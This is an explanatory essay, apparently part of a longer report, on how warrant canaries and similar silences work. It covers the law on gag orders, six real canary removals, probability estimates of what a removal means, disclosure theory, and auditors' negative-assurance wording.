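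### The argument that dropping a canary is disclosure

Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of Open Whisper Systems, argued against this view in September 2014. He said that if it is illegal to advertise that you have received a court order, it is also illegal to do anything deliberate that has the effect of advertising it. Every lawyer he had spoken to had indicated that removing a canary, or choosing not to update it, would probably have the same legal consequences as announcing the order. On his view, a canary that lapses by default offers no more legal protection than one that must be removed, such as a sign on a library wall.

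The wording of the law supports him, since the statute on national security letters forbids a provider to "disclose to any person" that the FBI has sought information, and people can disclose things without words. If a man tells a friend that closed curtains at noon will mean the police have called, and later closes them, he has told his friend about the police. Canaries come with similar instructions. The Qubes team asks readers to take special note if no new canary appears, and Sayari explains that a failure to renew may mean that one of its conditions no longer holds. Readers need these instructions to understand the signal, but a prosecutor could use them to show that the silence was a message.

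Bruce Schneier, who writes on computer security, also doubts that judges would accept the device. In *Australia Outlaws Warrant Canaries* (2015), he writes that he never believed the trick would work and that courts "generally aren't impressed by this sort of thing". He can imagine a secret warrant that forbids its recipient to trigger the canary, and adds that secret proceedings on the question might already be under way. Because such proceedings could be secret, the lack of a public ruling is weak evidence that nobody has litigated the point.

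The government could also avoid the argument about compelled lies by letting the canary lapse and then prosecuting the company for disclosure. The company would reply that it could have obeyed the gag only by lying, but a judge may have little sympathy because the company chose to publish the canary. EFF's argument is therefore much stronger against an order to keep publishing than against punishment afterwards.

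The courts have settled little, as a related case shows. Ladar Levison shut down his encrypted email service, Lavabit, in 2013 after receiving secret orders for customer data. He posted a message complaining that Congress had passed laws against speaking out "in situations like this", and journalists quickly guessed why he had closed the service. He was later held in contempt of court, but for delaying compliance with the orders rather than for the hint. This is weak evidence that the authorities tolerate hints, because they had an easier case to bring.

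EFF advises a company with a canary to get a lawyer when an order with a gag arrives and ask a court to rule that it need not publish false information, rather than resort to civil disobedience. Challenging the gag can tell the public much more than a missing canary could. In the Open Whisper Systems case, the government withdrew the gag after the ACLU intervened, and the public learned about the subpoena. In a February 2026 letter to technology companies about government subpoenas, EFF (2026) urged them to confirm that a court had ordered any gag, ask for the reason and strongly consider a challenge.

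### May a company publish the number zero?

A company that has received secret demands may want to publish exact figures, including a zero for kinds of demand it has never received. The US government has resisted this since 2013. In January 2014 it agreed to let companies report national security letters in bands of 1,000, or all national security demands together in bands of 250. That month Apple (2014) replaced the US figures in its November 2013 report, giving its total of national security demands for the first half of 2013 as 0–249.

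Congress put a similar scheme into law in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which offers four options. A company can report twice a year in bands of 1,000, with the most detailed breakdown by type of demand, or in bands of 500, with a little less detail. It can also combine all types of demand into one total, reported either in bands of 250 twice a year or in bands of 100 once a year after a delay of at least a year. A company that receives its first foreign intelligence order for a new product must generally wait 540 days before including that order in a twice-yearly report that separates demands by type.

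Every option starts at zero, so none openly shows the change from no demands to one, which is the only thing a canary reports. The options apply only to companies already subject to a gag, which supports EFF's reading of "0–249" as at least one demand. A company that has received no demands may write "none".

Twitter sued over these limits in October 2014, seeking to publish more exact figures than the bands allowed. Wexler describes the lawsuit as an attempt to affirm the company's right to publish a canary. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government in *Twitter v. Garland* (2023). The judges applied strict scrutiny but, after reading classified evidence, accepted that exact figures could help foreign adversaries work out how closely US agencies were watching a particular service. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

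The ruling concerned a ban on true statements. It did not decide whether the government can make a company publish a false one, and it does not stop a company that has never received a secret demand from saying so. It is a greater threat to canaries that deny one kind of order at a time, like Apple's sentence about Section 215. A company that has received a national security letter but no foreign intelligence order may want to deny receiving the second, and the government can now argue that any such denial gives an exact figure outside the permitted bands. In any future dispute about a canary, the government can also cite the case as authority that small numbers are worth keeping secret.

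### Australia's ban on saying that there is no warrant

Australia defeats a canary more simply, by forbidding the reassuring statement itself. Under a 2015 data-retention law, anyone who discloses the "existence or non-existence" of a journalist information warrant commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. Agencies need such a warrant to search a journalist's phone and internet records for the identity of a source.

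The 2015 provision is narrower than the title of Schneier's post, *Australia Outlaws Warrant Canaries*, suggests. It covers only this one type of warrant and leaves a provider free to deny that it has received, for example, a US national security letter. But Australia had already used the same phrase in 1995 for warrants to intercept communications, so a provider there has less freedom than the 2015 law alone would allow.

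A US law of this kind would be much harder to defend. The US government has justified its gags partly by arguing that they cover only what a recipient learned from the government, and that argument would not apply to a company that has received no demand. Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment, only a narrower freedom of political communication that its courts have found implied in the constitution. The Australian rule requires every provider to keep quiet about journalist information warrants whether or not it has received one, so customers can infer nothing from the absence of a canary.

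## How should a missing or withdrawn statement be read?

A warrant canary works only if its readers treat a missing statement as a sign of a secret order. Between 2014 and 2024, six well-known canaries disappeared or changed, and many readers drew that conclusion. Only two of the six organisations have confirmed that the authorities had secretly contacted them.

### Six canaries that disappeared or changed

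Apple's November 2013 report said that the company had never received an order under Section 215. This canary was missing from the next two reports, and readers noticed in September 2014. In the blog post *About Apple's Dead Warrant Canary*, emptywheel guessed that a first Section 215 order to Apple in 2013 might have been for records of the web addresses people visited.

Ars Technica's *No, Apple probably didn't get new secret gov't orders* offered a more ordinary explanation for the missing sentence. Apple had by then adopted the Justice Department's reporting bands, which make it hard for a company to also say it has received no orders of one particular kind. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at EFF, told Ars Technica that the band showed only that Apple had changed its practice to match the department's guidance. Yet in 2013 EFF had written that it would be safe to assume an order if the sentence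 disappeared from the next report, without allowing for a change in the reporting rules.

It isn't clear that Apple's canary had gone. Apple's *Update on National Security and Law Enforcement Orders* (2014) contains the line "We did not receive any orders for bulk data", which is close to the original denial because bulk collection had made Section 215 notorious. But the figures beside it cover only the first half of 2013. Techdirt filed its story, *Did Apple Keep Or Remove Its Warrant Canary Concerning PATRIOT Act Requests?* (2014), under "unclear", and Apple did not confirm either reading.

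Pinterest, an image-sharing site, gave its readers better grounds for suspicion. From July 2013 its quarterly reports included the line "National Security: 0". In 2015 this became "0-249", and the reporting period changed from a quarter to half a year, the interval US rules set for that band. EFF thought the change strongly implied that Pinterest had received a demand, since otherwise it could have kept reporting zero. ITPro's *Has Pinterest been targeted by the FBI?* said only that Pinterest had "potentially" received at least one.

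Apple had almost certainly received other national security demands before it adopted the bands, so its switch revealed little. Pinterest had been reporting zero, and it gave up that reassuring figure by moving to a band. A cautious lawyer might still have recommended the move before any demand arrived, so that the first one would not show later. This seems less likely than Pinterest having received a demand, but nobody outside the company can rule it out.

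Reddit, a discussion site, left the canary out of its report for 2015, which it published on 31 March 2016. When users asked whether Reddit had received a request, the chief executive, Steve Huffman, replied that he had been "advised not to say anything one way or the other". Meyer (2016), in *How Reddit Strongly Hinted It Received a Secret Surveillance Order*, wrote that the deletion strongly implied that it had. Schneier (2016), in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, stated that Reddit had received a national security letter, but admitted that this was not very useful to know. Such a letter can affect one user or millions, and readers could not tell how many this one affected or whether Reddit was fighting it.

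The email collective Riseup later gave a full account of what had happened, so its users could compare their guesses with the facts. It aimed to renew its canary about once a quarter, but did not renew it after 16 August 2016. Users began to find hidden messages in its tweets, including one about having no plans for "pulling the plug". By late November, according to The Intercept (2016), some were speculating that the authorities had compromised Riseup, or that it was fighting a secret national security order in court. A member of the collective denied that it had ever received a national security order of any kind, but would not comment on whether it had received any request for user data since August.

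Riseup (2017) explained on 16 February that the FBI had served it with two sealed warrants, one about the contact address of an extortion ring that attacked websites and the other about an account used to extort money with ransomware. A gag order had forbidden Riseup to mention either. It complied with the warrants after exhausting its legal options.

Users had correctly guessed that Riseup was under a gag, but the two warrants were very different from what they feared. Riseup blamed the breadth of its canary, which a minor event could trigger as easily as a major one. In November, Riseup was willing to deny receiving national security orders but not requests in general, so a careful reader could have suspected an ordinary criminal order with a gag attached.

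SpiderOak, a storage company, announced in August 2018 that it would replace its canary with a transparency report every six months. It said that collecting the canary's three signatures took time, so a canary could come out a day or two late, which worried some users. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported that the service had gone down for several hours the week before the announcement. SpiderOak blamed a miscommunication with its internet provider about scheduled maintenance, but many users on Reddit said they were looking for alternatives.

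Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, first concluded that the canary had worked, because a company that merely wanted a new format would presumably have explained the change. SpiderOak then published an explanation, which Schneier rejected. He wrote that the company either had a national security letter and was pretending otherwise, or had completely misunderstood what a canary is. A SpiderOak employee replied in the comments that the canary was still up and that the company had received no such letter, warrant or subpoena. Another commenter doubted that an employee would know, since earlier recipients of these letters could not tell their own staff.

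Schneier's suspicion was understandable but probably too strong. A gagged company could have kept quiet, but SpiderOak issued an explicit denial, and in 2018 no US court was known to have upheld an order to lie. The denial should therefore count as some evidence. SpiderOak's *Transparency Report* still lists zero national security letters, but warns that the company "might not be able to inform you" about a secret subpoena. That caveat makes the zero weaker evidence than the signed canary was.

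The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, removed its canary on 26 February 2024. The canary was a picture with a statement that no agency anywhere had ever contacted the foundation in a way that required secrecy. The developer who deleted it wrote in a public note on the code change, which The Block quotes, that the reason was a "voluntary enquiry from a state authority that included a requirement for confidentiality". Readers therefore did not have to infer why the canary was gone, but Blockworks' *Ethereum Foundation removes warrant canary after 'voluntary enquiry from a state authority'* reports that the disclosure went unnoticed for weeks.

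The note did not name the authority. Roberts (2024) reported in March that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had sent subpoenas to American companies about their dealings with the foundation. Because the subpoenas went to other organisations, they do not show who had contacted the foundation, though they made the regulator an obvious suspect. The same canary had also been removed once before, in 2018, apparently by mistake, so anyone who took that removal as a signal was probably wrong.

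### Canary Watch and the innocent lapse

EFF, the Freedom of the Press Foundation and three partners launched Canary Watch in 2015 to list canaries, monitor them for changes and learn how they behave in general. The site began with 11 canaries and had 50 within four months and almost 70 after a year, with requests to add dozens more.

According to EFF, publishers often renewed these canaries days or weeks late, or not at all. Some canaries moved to a new web address without warning, some changed slightly in wording or grammar, and some vanished along with the whole website. Others disappeared and later returned unchanged. The monitors had many false alarms and usually could not tell whether a given change was one. After a year the coalition closed the project and said that no court order or government request had prompted the decision. EFF concluded that readers of a changed canary have to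 rely on speculation and circumstantial evidence as long as the gags stand.

EFF did not publish how often canaries lapse for innocent reasons, which is the figure a reader most needs. The Intercept counted ten updates to Riseup's canary before the missed one, at intervals from just over two months to more than four. By that standard, the canary was not yet late when the rumours started. The Riseup member agreed that this was "a bad system" and that the canary should have had a specific date.

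### How likely is it that a removal means an order?

Suppose that 1,000 companies publish canaries. In a given year, 2% of them receive a secret order, and 90% of those remove their canaries. Of the companies that receive no order, 10% let their canaries lapse for innocent reasons. Then 18 of the 20 companies with orders drop their canaries, but so do 98 of the 980 without one. Only 18 of the 116 missing canaries, or about 16%, disappeared because of an order.

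These figures are made up, but an innocent lapse rate of 10% does not look high compared with what Canary Watch found. The result depends heavily on this rate.

| Innocent lapses per year | Removals after an order | Innocent removals | Chance that a removal means an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |

For a company that wants its canary to be informative, forgetting to renew it is therefore a bigger problem than being unwilling to remove it. If every company with an order removed its canary, instead of 90% of them, the chance that a missing canary means an order would rise only from 16% to 17%. Fixed renewal dates, reminders and a spare signer would raise it far more.

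Readers can also judge a missing canary more reliably by waiting. Suppose nine in ten forgetful publishers post a late canary within a month, and no company with an order does. After a month, all 18 real signals remain but only about 10 innocent lapses do, so the probability of an order rises to 65%, as if lapses had been rare from the start.

Asking the company for comment also helps. If every company with an order declines to comment, but only one in five of the others does, a refusal raises the probability of an order from 16% to 48%. If the canary stays missing for a month and the company then refuses to comment, the probability rises to about 90%, provided that forgetful companies are no more likely than others to refuse. Reddit's case looks roughly like this, so it probably received an order, but Schneier was wrong to treat that as a fact.

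The starting probability of an order matters just as much. At a large platform holding data on many millions of people, the yearly chance of a first secret order might be 20% rather than 2%. The probability that a removal was due to an order would then be 69%, even with a 10% rate of innocent lapses. For a hobby site with a few hundred users, the chance of an order may be so low that nearly every removal is innocent.

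Even a reader who is sure that an order arrived may not know what kind. Riseup's original canary covered every sort of secret request. If sealed criminal warrants are four times as common as national security orders, then even when an order certainly caused the removal, there is only a one-in-five chance that it was a national security order. The order may also affect very few users. Riseup had roughly 150,000 email users in 2016, and each of its two warrants concerned a single address or account. By contrast, an order for a company's encryption keys could expose every user at once, so users would have a reason to leave if a canary covering only such orders disappeared.

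A good explanation can make a withdrawal harmless. Cloudflare, which protects websites against attacks, publishes several canaries, including one stating that it had never cut off a customer because of political pressure. It removed that line after it stopped serving 8chan, a forum linked to mass shootings. In *First Half 2019 Transparency Report and an Update on a Warrant Canary* (2019), Cloudflare wrote that it could have argued the line was still true but did not want to parse its own words. It also promised to report any future case. Readers could check most of this because Cloudflare had dropped 8chan publicly four months earlier. By contrast, SpiderOak's explanation was that collecting signatures was inconvenient, which no outsider could check.

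### Why silence should mean the worst, and when it need not

In its simplest form, the economic theory of silence supports the most suspicious reading of a missing statement. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if a speaker can disclose the truth without expense or penalty and cannot lie, the audience should assume the worst about anything the speaker leaves out.

Suppose a seller knows a product's quality on a scale from 1 to 5 and wants buyers to think it is as high as possible. The seller can either prove the quality or say nothing.

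1. A seller with a 5 will prove it, since nothing could look better.
2. Buyers know this, so they take silence to mean something from 1 to 4, or 2.5 on average. Sellers with a 3 or a 4 now do better by proving it.
3. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, with an average of 1.5, so a seller with a 2 speaks up too.
4. Only the seller with a 1 is left, and buyers who hear nothing should assume a 1.

If a company can renew its canary with almost no effort and would never lie, its failure to renew can mean only that the statement has become false. Economists call this unravelling. One commenter on Schneier's post about SpiderOak applied much the same rule, writing that any change to a canary, "however explained, means the worst".

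In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that the argument fails when the speaker may have nothing to disclose. A seller who never had the product tested also stays silent, and buyers cannot tell that seller from one hiding a bad result. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) credits this standard model to Dye and to a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon.

Suppose that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the seller knows it with probability q. An informed seller discloses when the quality is above some threshold t and hides it otherwise. At exactly t, the seller must be indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet, so t has to equal the average quality that buyers expect from a silent seller. Silent sellers come in two groups. A share 1 − q of all sellers know nothing, and their average quality is 1/2. A share qt know that their quality is below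 t, and their average is t/2. So:

t = [ (1 − q)/2 + qt²/2 ] / [ (1 − q) + qt ]

which simplifies to:

t = √(1 − q) / ( 1 + √(1 − q) )

| Chance that the seller is informed | Threshold, and best estimate of a silent seller's quality | Chance of silence | Share of silent sellers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

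If sellers are informed only half the time, silence is a mildly bad sign. Buyers should lower their estimate from 0.5 to 0.41, and most silent sellers are honest. If sellers are informed 90% of the time, the estimate drops to 0.24, and about two-thirds of the silent sellers are hiding a poor result. Even at 99%, sellers with the worst 9% of results can stay silent, because buyers can't tell them apart from the few who really know nothing.

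When a company misses a canary, forgetfulness is a possible innocent explanation, as ignorance is in the model. The Qubes team keeps to a fairly regular schedule, so a missing canary would be hard to attribute to carelessness. Riseup's irregular dates unintentionally made a missing canary easier to explain that way. Both the model and the removal calculation imply that readers should judge a missing statement by how reliably the publisher issued earlier ones. The absence of a canary therefore reveals almost nothing about a company that never published one.

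In Dye's model, the seller cannot choose whether to be informed, but real speakers can often decide how hard to look. A company that suspects a bad result may skip the test and then truthfully say that it knows of no problem. According to *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, a 2009 model by Henry shows that speakers may instead do extra research when the audience cannot see how much they have done, to counter the suspicion that they publish only their good results.

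Penalties for keeping quiet may not increase disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a later result of Dye's in which higher damages for hiding bad news lead sellers to disclose less. If investors expect compensation whenever a seller turns out to have hidden something, they have less reason to be cautious about a silent seller and will pay more for what it sells, which makes silence more attractive. Stronger detection by an auditor has the same effect in the model. Schantl and Wagenhofer (2024) find that the paradox disappears if sellers lose enough reputation when they are caught.

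### Are people suspicious enough?

The theory assumes that the audience works through the steps above. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game played for cash. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to the receiver, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more the closer the guess was to the number, and the sender earned more the higher the guess was.

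Senders showed their high numbers and hid their low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender said nothing. If everyone had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assume, senders would have shown every number above 1, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever a sender said nothing. Suppose that senders hide only the 1s and 2s. The average hidden number is then 1.5, but a receiver who ignores the silence will guess 3, so a sender with a 2 is better off saying nothing.

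The senders seem to have withheld information deliberately. When the experimenters asked players what they expected others to do, the senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trusting receivers withheld more. VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that governments should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

There seems to be no direct replication, so it is uncertain how far the result extends beyond the original players. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites a newer laboratory experiment on a related question, how people selectively disclose evidence.

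Jin and colleagues found the excess trust "in the absence of repeated feedback", and canary readers get hardly any feedback. Riseup's users waited about three months for an explanation, and Reddit's and Pinterest's users have had none in a decade. Readers therefore have no way to learn how often their suspicions are wrong, or what they missed by ignoring a canary.

This may be why the two groups make opposite mistakes. The commenters on Schneier's blog were much more suspicious than the laboratory receivers, and some would accept no innocent explanation. But they had chosen to read a security blog, and most people behave more like the Ethereum Foundation's audience, which failed to notice for weeks that a statement was missing. A body that relies on silence to warn the public should expect that few people will notice the warning and that some of those who do will exaggerate it.

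### Apple, Google and Meta on the British notices

In 2025, two companies answered the same question about secret British orders in almost the same words. One had received an order, and the other later said it had not.

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The company is not allowed to reveal that it has received one. According to EFF, the government issued such a notice to Apple in January 2025. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. The press reported the notice in February, and Apple withdrew the feature in Britain the same month.

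US senator Ron Wyden asked several companies whether they had received similar demands, and set out their answers in a letter of 28 July to the US director of national intelligence (Wyden, 2025). Apple replied that if it had received a notice, British law would bar it from telling Congress. Google also did not answer the question, saying only that if it had received a notice, it could not disclose it. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, replied on 17 March that it had not received an order to "backdoor" its encrypted services like the one the press had described for Apple.

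Many readers took Google's reply to mean it had received a notice. The Pixel Envy blog post *Google Has Also Probably Received a U.K. Backdoor Demand* reasoned that a company that had received no notice could simply say "no". *Senator calls for US to pressure UK over Attacks on Encryption* (2025), a press release from the British campaign group Open Rights Group, pointed out that Google had refused to deny receiving one.

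Google did deny it two days after Wyden's letter. It first said that it had received no demand for a "backdoor" and had never built one, in a statement added to The Record's *Wyden asks White House to scrutinize UK surveillance laws*. According to TechSpot's *Google says it never received a UK demand for encryption backdoor*, a spokesperson then told TechCrunch that Google had not received a technical capability notice. The second denial is stronger, because a notice need not demand anything that a company would call a backdoor. Meta's answer, which Wyden called unequivocal, has the same weakness as Google's first, because it would be true even if Meta had received a notice on some other subject.

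If Google's denial is true, as it probably is, Pixel Envy's reasoning failed because of something Grossman and Milgrom's model leaves out. Even a company with nothing to hide has a reason to avoid saying "no", because it will have to say something different if the answer changes. To avoid this, it has to give the same evasive reply from the start, whether or not it has received a notice. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google had such a policy or was just following a cautious lawyer's advice.

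Readers were right about Apple, but they had much more to go on than what the company said. Unlike Google, which had changed nothing, Apple had removed a security feature for a whole country, and newspapers were quoting officials about the reason.

Official confirmation took almost two years. On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal stated in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (reported in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Until then, ministers had refused to confirm or deny the notice, arguing that confirmation would damage national security. The tribunal disagreed. It inferred that the government had authorised some of the briefings behind the press reports, so confirmation would tell hostile actors little they did not already know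 (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

Much is still secret, and the tribunal accepted that publishing the notice's content would harm national security. It has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, but the parties are aiming for a hearing on that in the first half of 2027. The press has reported that the government withdrew one notice and issued a second that covers only British users.

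Meta and Google have started something like warrant canaries in Britain, probably without intending to. Both have denied receiving such an order, so if either later refused to repeat its denial, that would be much more suspicious than Google's first non-answer was.

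## What do auditors promise when they say nothing came to their attention?

Google and Meta could word their replies about British notices however they liked, but professional standards prescribe both the auditor's phrase "nothing has come to our attention" and the work that must come before it. An auditor who uses the phrase promises to have done that work and followed up anything suspicious, but does not promise that the figures are right.

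Many countries base their rules on the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). A company's own auditor uses ISRE 2410 to review its half-year or quarterly accounts, while an accountant who is not the company's auditor uses ISRE 2400. ISAE 3000 covers most other subjects, such as emissions figures or compliance with a law.

### The work behind the two levels of assurance

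IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance by how much risk may remain that the practitioner gives the wrong conclusion when information is materially misstated. Information is materially misstated if it is wrong by enough to affect its users' decisions. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce this risk to "an acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the risk may be higher, as long as the work is likely to raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

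The IAASB accepts that limited assurance can fall anywhere from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, and that nobody can ordinarily quantify it. A reader therefore cannot look up how likely a review is to detect a misstatement, even though most reviews end with almost the same sentence.

According to ICAEW, practitioners apply the same threshold of materiality at both levels of assurance, so both concern problems of the same size. The levels differ in the work practitioners do.

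| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Identify areas where a material misstatement is likely | Identify and assess the risks of material misstatement |
| Internal controls | Consider how the company prepared the information | Check the design of the relevant controls and whether the company uses them, and sometimes test how well they work |
| Main evidence | Often questions to staff and comparisons between figures | Also tests of controls and evidence from outside the company |
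| Precision of comparisons | May show only whether trends point in the expected direction | Enough to identify a material misstatement |
| Clean conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company has broken the law in question | "In our opinion", the company has complied with it "in all material respects" |

Suppose a company invents a large customer to inflate its sales. An auditor reviewing the half-year accounts may notice that sales rose unusually fast, ask the finance director why, and be told about the new customer. If the answer fits what the auditor already knows about the business, the review may go no further. In an audit, the auditor might write to the customer to confirm what it owes, which is much more likely to expose the fraud. Reviews are therefore weakest against fraud by senior managers, who are often the people answering the questions.

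A half-year review is stronger than this list of procedures suggests, because the auditor already knows the company from its annual audit. ICAEW contrasts this with a company's carbon footprint, which one employee may have calculated on a spreadsheet. Such figures have no double-entry bookkeeping and perhaps no established trends to support them, so questions and comparisons may catch few errors. The same phrase can therefore mean much less in a report on emissions than in a report on accounts.

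The phrase can also mean different things in different countries. IAASB's *Explanatory Memorandum, Proposed International Standard on Review Engagements 2410 (Revised)* (2026) notes that the board has not revised ISRE 2410 since 2005. Some countries have since updated their own versions, which has made auditors' work and reports inconsistent. IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Review Engagements 2410 (Revised)* (2026), which was open for comment until 3 September 2026, keeps the negative form of the conclusion.

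### What happens when something does come to their attention

Under ISAE 3000, a reviewer who begins to suspect a material misstatement must do more work until they can conclude either that the figures are probably sound or that they are materially wrong. The IAASB draft on interim accounts contains a similar duty. The board also forbids practitioners to use insufficient evidence for reasonable assurance as a reason to switch to limited assurance.

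If the figures are wrong, the company can correct them before it publishes. "Nothing has come to our attention" refers only to the figures as published, so a clean report can follow a review that uncovered serious mistakes. Leaving out the corrected mistakes is not suppression, since the published figures no longer contain them, but readers do not learn that the company's first version was wrong, which might be a reason to distrust its next one.

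When the company will not make the correction, or the reviewer cannot get the evidence, the standard prescribes the response.

| Situation | Conclusion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A material error with contained effects | Qualified | Nothing came to our attention "except for the effect of the matter described" |
| A material error that affects the information as a whole | Adverse | The company's statement "does not present fairly" its compliance |
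| Missing evidence with contained possible effects | Qualified | As above, but for the possible effects of what is missing |
| Missing evidence that could affect the information as a whole | Disclaimer | "We do not express a conclusion" |

The IAASB requires a practitioner who lacks evidence on one point and knows of a material error on another to describe both, which prevents the practitioner from using a disclaimer to hide the error. Any conclusion other than a clean one also needs a section explaining the reason for it. A practitioner who follows these rules therefore has to write a visibly different report when there is bad news.

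The remaining option, where the law allows it, is to withdraw, in which case there may be no report to read.

### Comfort letters and the 135-day limit

Underwriters often ask the accountants who write their comfort letters whether sales have fallen or debt has grown since the last accounts. In the US, the PCAOB standard lets accountants give negative assurance about such changes only up to a date less than 135 days after the end of the last period they audited or reviewed.

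Auditors who have audited the accounts to 31 December can give negative assurance about changes up to 14 May. If they have also reviewed the quarter to 31 March, the limit moves to mid-August (14 August in the standard's own example, 12 August by a strict count). After that, they may only list what they did and what they found, and the underwriters have to draw their own conclusions.

The 135 days run from the end of the last period that the accountants audited or reviewed, so they can extend their negative assurance only by auditing or reviewing a later period, not by writing another letter. This is a better design than that of most standing statements, such as warrant canaries, which a company can keep current by repeating them. The rule makes sense because the accountants' checks between audits or reviews are light, and usually consist of reading the minutes of meetings and questioning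 company officials.

The PCAOB standard also restricts vague language. Accountants may not describe their work with words such as "check", "test" or "limited review" unless the letter explains what they did. They also may not add that nothing else of interest came to their attention, because they cannot know everything that might interest an underwriter. They should not comment on "adverse changes", since that term has no settled meaning, but they can report that long-term debt rose or net sales fell.

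Even a precisely worded letter can hide a decline. The auditors compare whole periods, so if sales collapsed in April and more than recovered in May, they would report no decrease. The PCAOB points out that underwriters sometimes ask for a comparison that starts from an earlier date, which makes an earlier rise more likely to mask a recent fall. Investors cannot check for this themselves, because the terms of the sample letters bar underwriters from quoting them to investors.

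Securities lawyers write similar letters. In a typical US offering, lawyers for the company and the underwriters help draft the offering document and attend meetings at which the underwriters question the company's managers. When the sale closes, the lawyers state in a letter to the underwriters that nothing came to their attention that made them believe the document was materially false or misleading. They exclude the financial figures, which they leave to the accountants.

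Lawyers have no equivalent of the PCAOB's detailed standard, so it is harder to tell from their letter how much checking they did. But underwriters normally make the letter a condition of completing the sale. A lawyer who finds a problem can therefore hold up the sale by declining to sign, without revealing what the client said in confidence.

### When the auditor or the lawyer leaves

An auditor's departure can also be a warning, and US rules require a listed company to announce it within four business days in a filing called Form 8-K. The company must state whether the auditor resigned and describe any serious disagreements they had in roughly the last two years. It must also disclose certain warnings from the auditor, such as that the auditor could no longer rely on what managers said. The company then has to ask the auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with this account,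 and publish the reply. These rules make it harder to present a resignation in protest as a routine change, although the company does not have to give a reason for the resignation.

Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro Computer in October 2024, writing that it could no longer rely on statements by management and the board's audit committee. The shares fell by about a third in a day. In December, a special committee of the board reported finding no evidence of misconduct by managers, and in February 2025 a new auditor gave the accounts a clean opinion. Investors had learned something important from the resignation, that the auditor no longer trusted the managers, but this did not show that the accounts were wrong.

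Lawyers usually owe their clients stricter confidentiality than auditors do. A lawyer who discovers that a client is using the lawyer's work to commit fraud has to stop helping, which often means withdrawing. If the lawyer leaves quietly, outsiders may go on relying on documents the lawyer prepared. In 1980 the law firm Singer Hutner resigned from OPM Leasing, a computer-leasing company that had obtained loans by fraud, but did not tell the lawyers who replaced it what it knew. OPM then obtained more fraudulent loans.

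The American Bar Association's model rules allow what lawyers call a "noisy withdrawal", in which a lawyer gives notice of having withdrawn and disavows an earlier opinion or document without explaining why. As with the removal of a warrant canary, outsiders learn that something is wrong but not what. A disavowal is a much clearer signal, though, because it is deliberate, while a canary can lapse because someone forgot to renew it. It is also on firmer legal ground, since the profession's own rules provide for it.

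In 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring lawyers for listed companies to make noisy withdrawals in some cases. Many lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them. The SEC's final 2003 rules required lawyers only to report evidence of serious violations to senior people inside the company. That year, the American Bar Association also changed its model rules to let lawyers reveal some client frauds openly, so lawyers in states that follow those rules now have less need for a coded signal.

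### Do readers notice the difference between the levels?

Companies that pay for assurance on their sustainability reports can often choose the level, and most choose the lower one. *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, in which fewer than 10% of those publishing sustainability reports had obtained reasonable assurance, the higher level.

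To test whether readers allow enough for this, the researchers ran an experiment with 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students standing in for ordinary investors. All read about a fictional electronics manufacturer that had beaten its target for saving water. Some saw an auditor's report that gave reasonable assurance, and others one that gave limited assurance. They then rated, on scales from 1 to 11, how confident they were that the water figures were fairly stated, accurate and complete. The table shows the average ratings.

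| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |

The students were also less confident in limited assurance than in reasonable assurance, but the gap was only about half as large as the auditors'. The two groups were almost equally confident in reasonable assurance. The auditors, who give limited assurance for a living, rated their confidence in it slightly below the middle of the scale.

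Some subgroup results are starker. Students who read that the company reported mainly for investors gave accuracy an average rating of 7.03 with reasonable assurance and 7.00 with limited assurance. Auditors in the same situation gave average ratings of 7.26 and 5.72. But each of these groups had only about 30 members, and students who read that the company reported for a wider audience did distinguish between the levels.

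Ordinary readers would probably do worse than these students, who had to answer questions about the level of assurance correctly before they could continue. Many investors will never open the auditor's report. But Bhaskar and colleagues treat the auditors' ratings as a benchmark, not as the correct answer, and part of the gap could come from auditors being too pessimistic about limited assurance.

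An earlier experiment, Sheldon's *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances* (2016), found an even weaker response. Nonprofessional investors found a company's greenhouse gas emissions figures credible, and about equally credible at either level of assurance.

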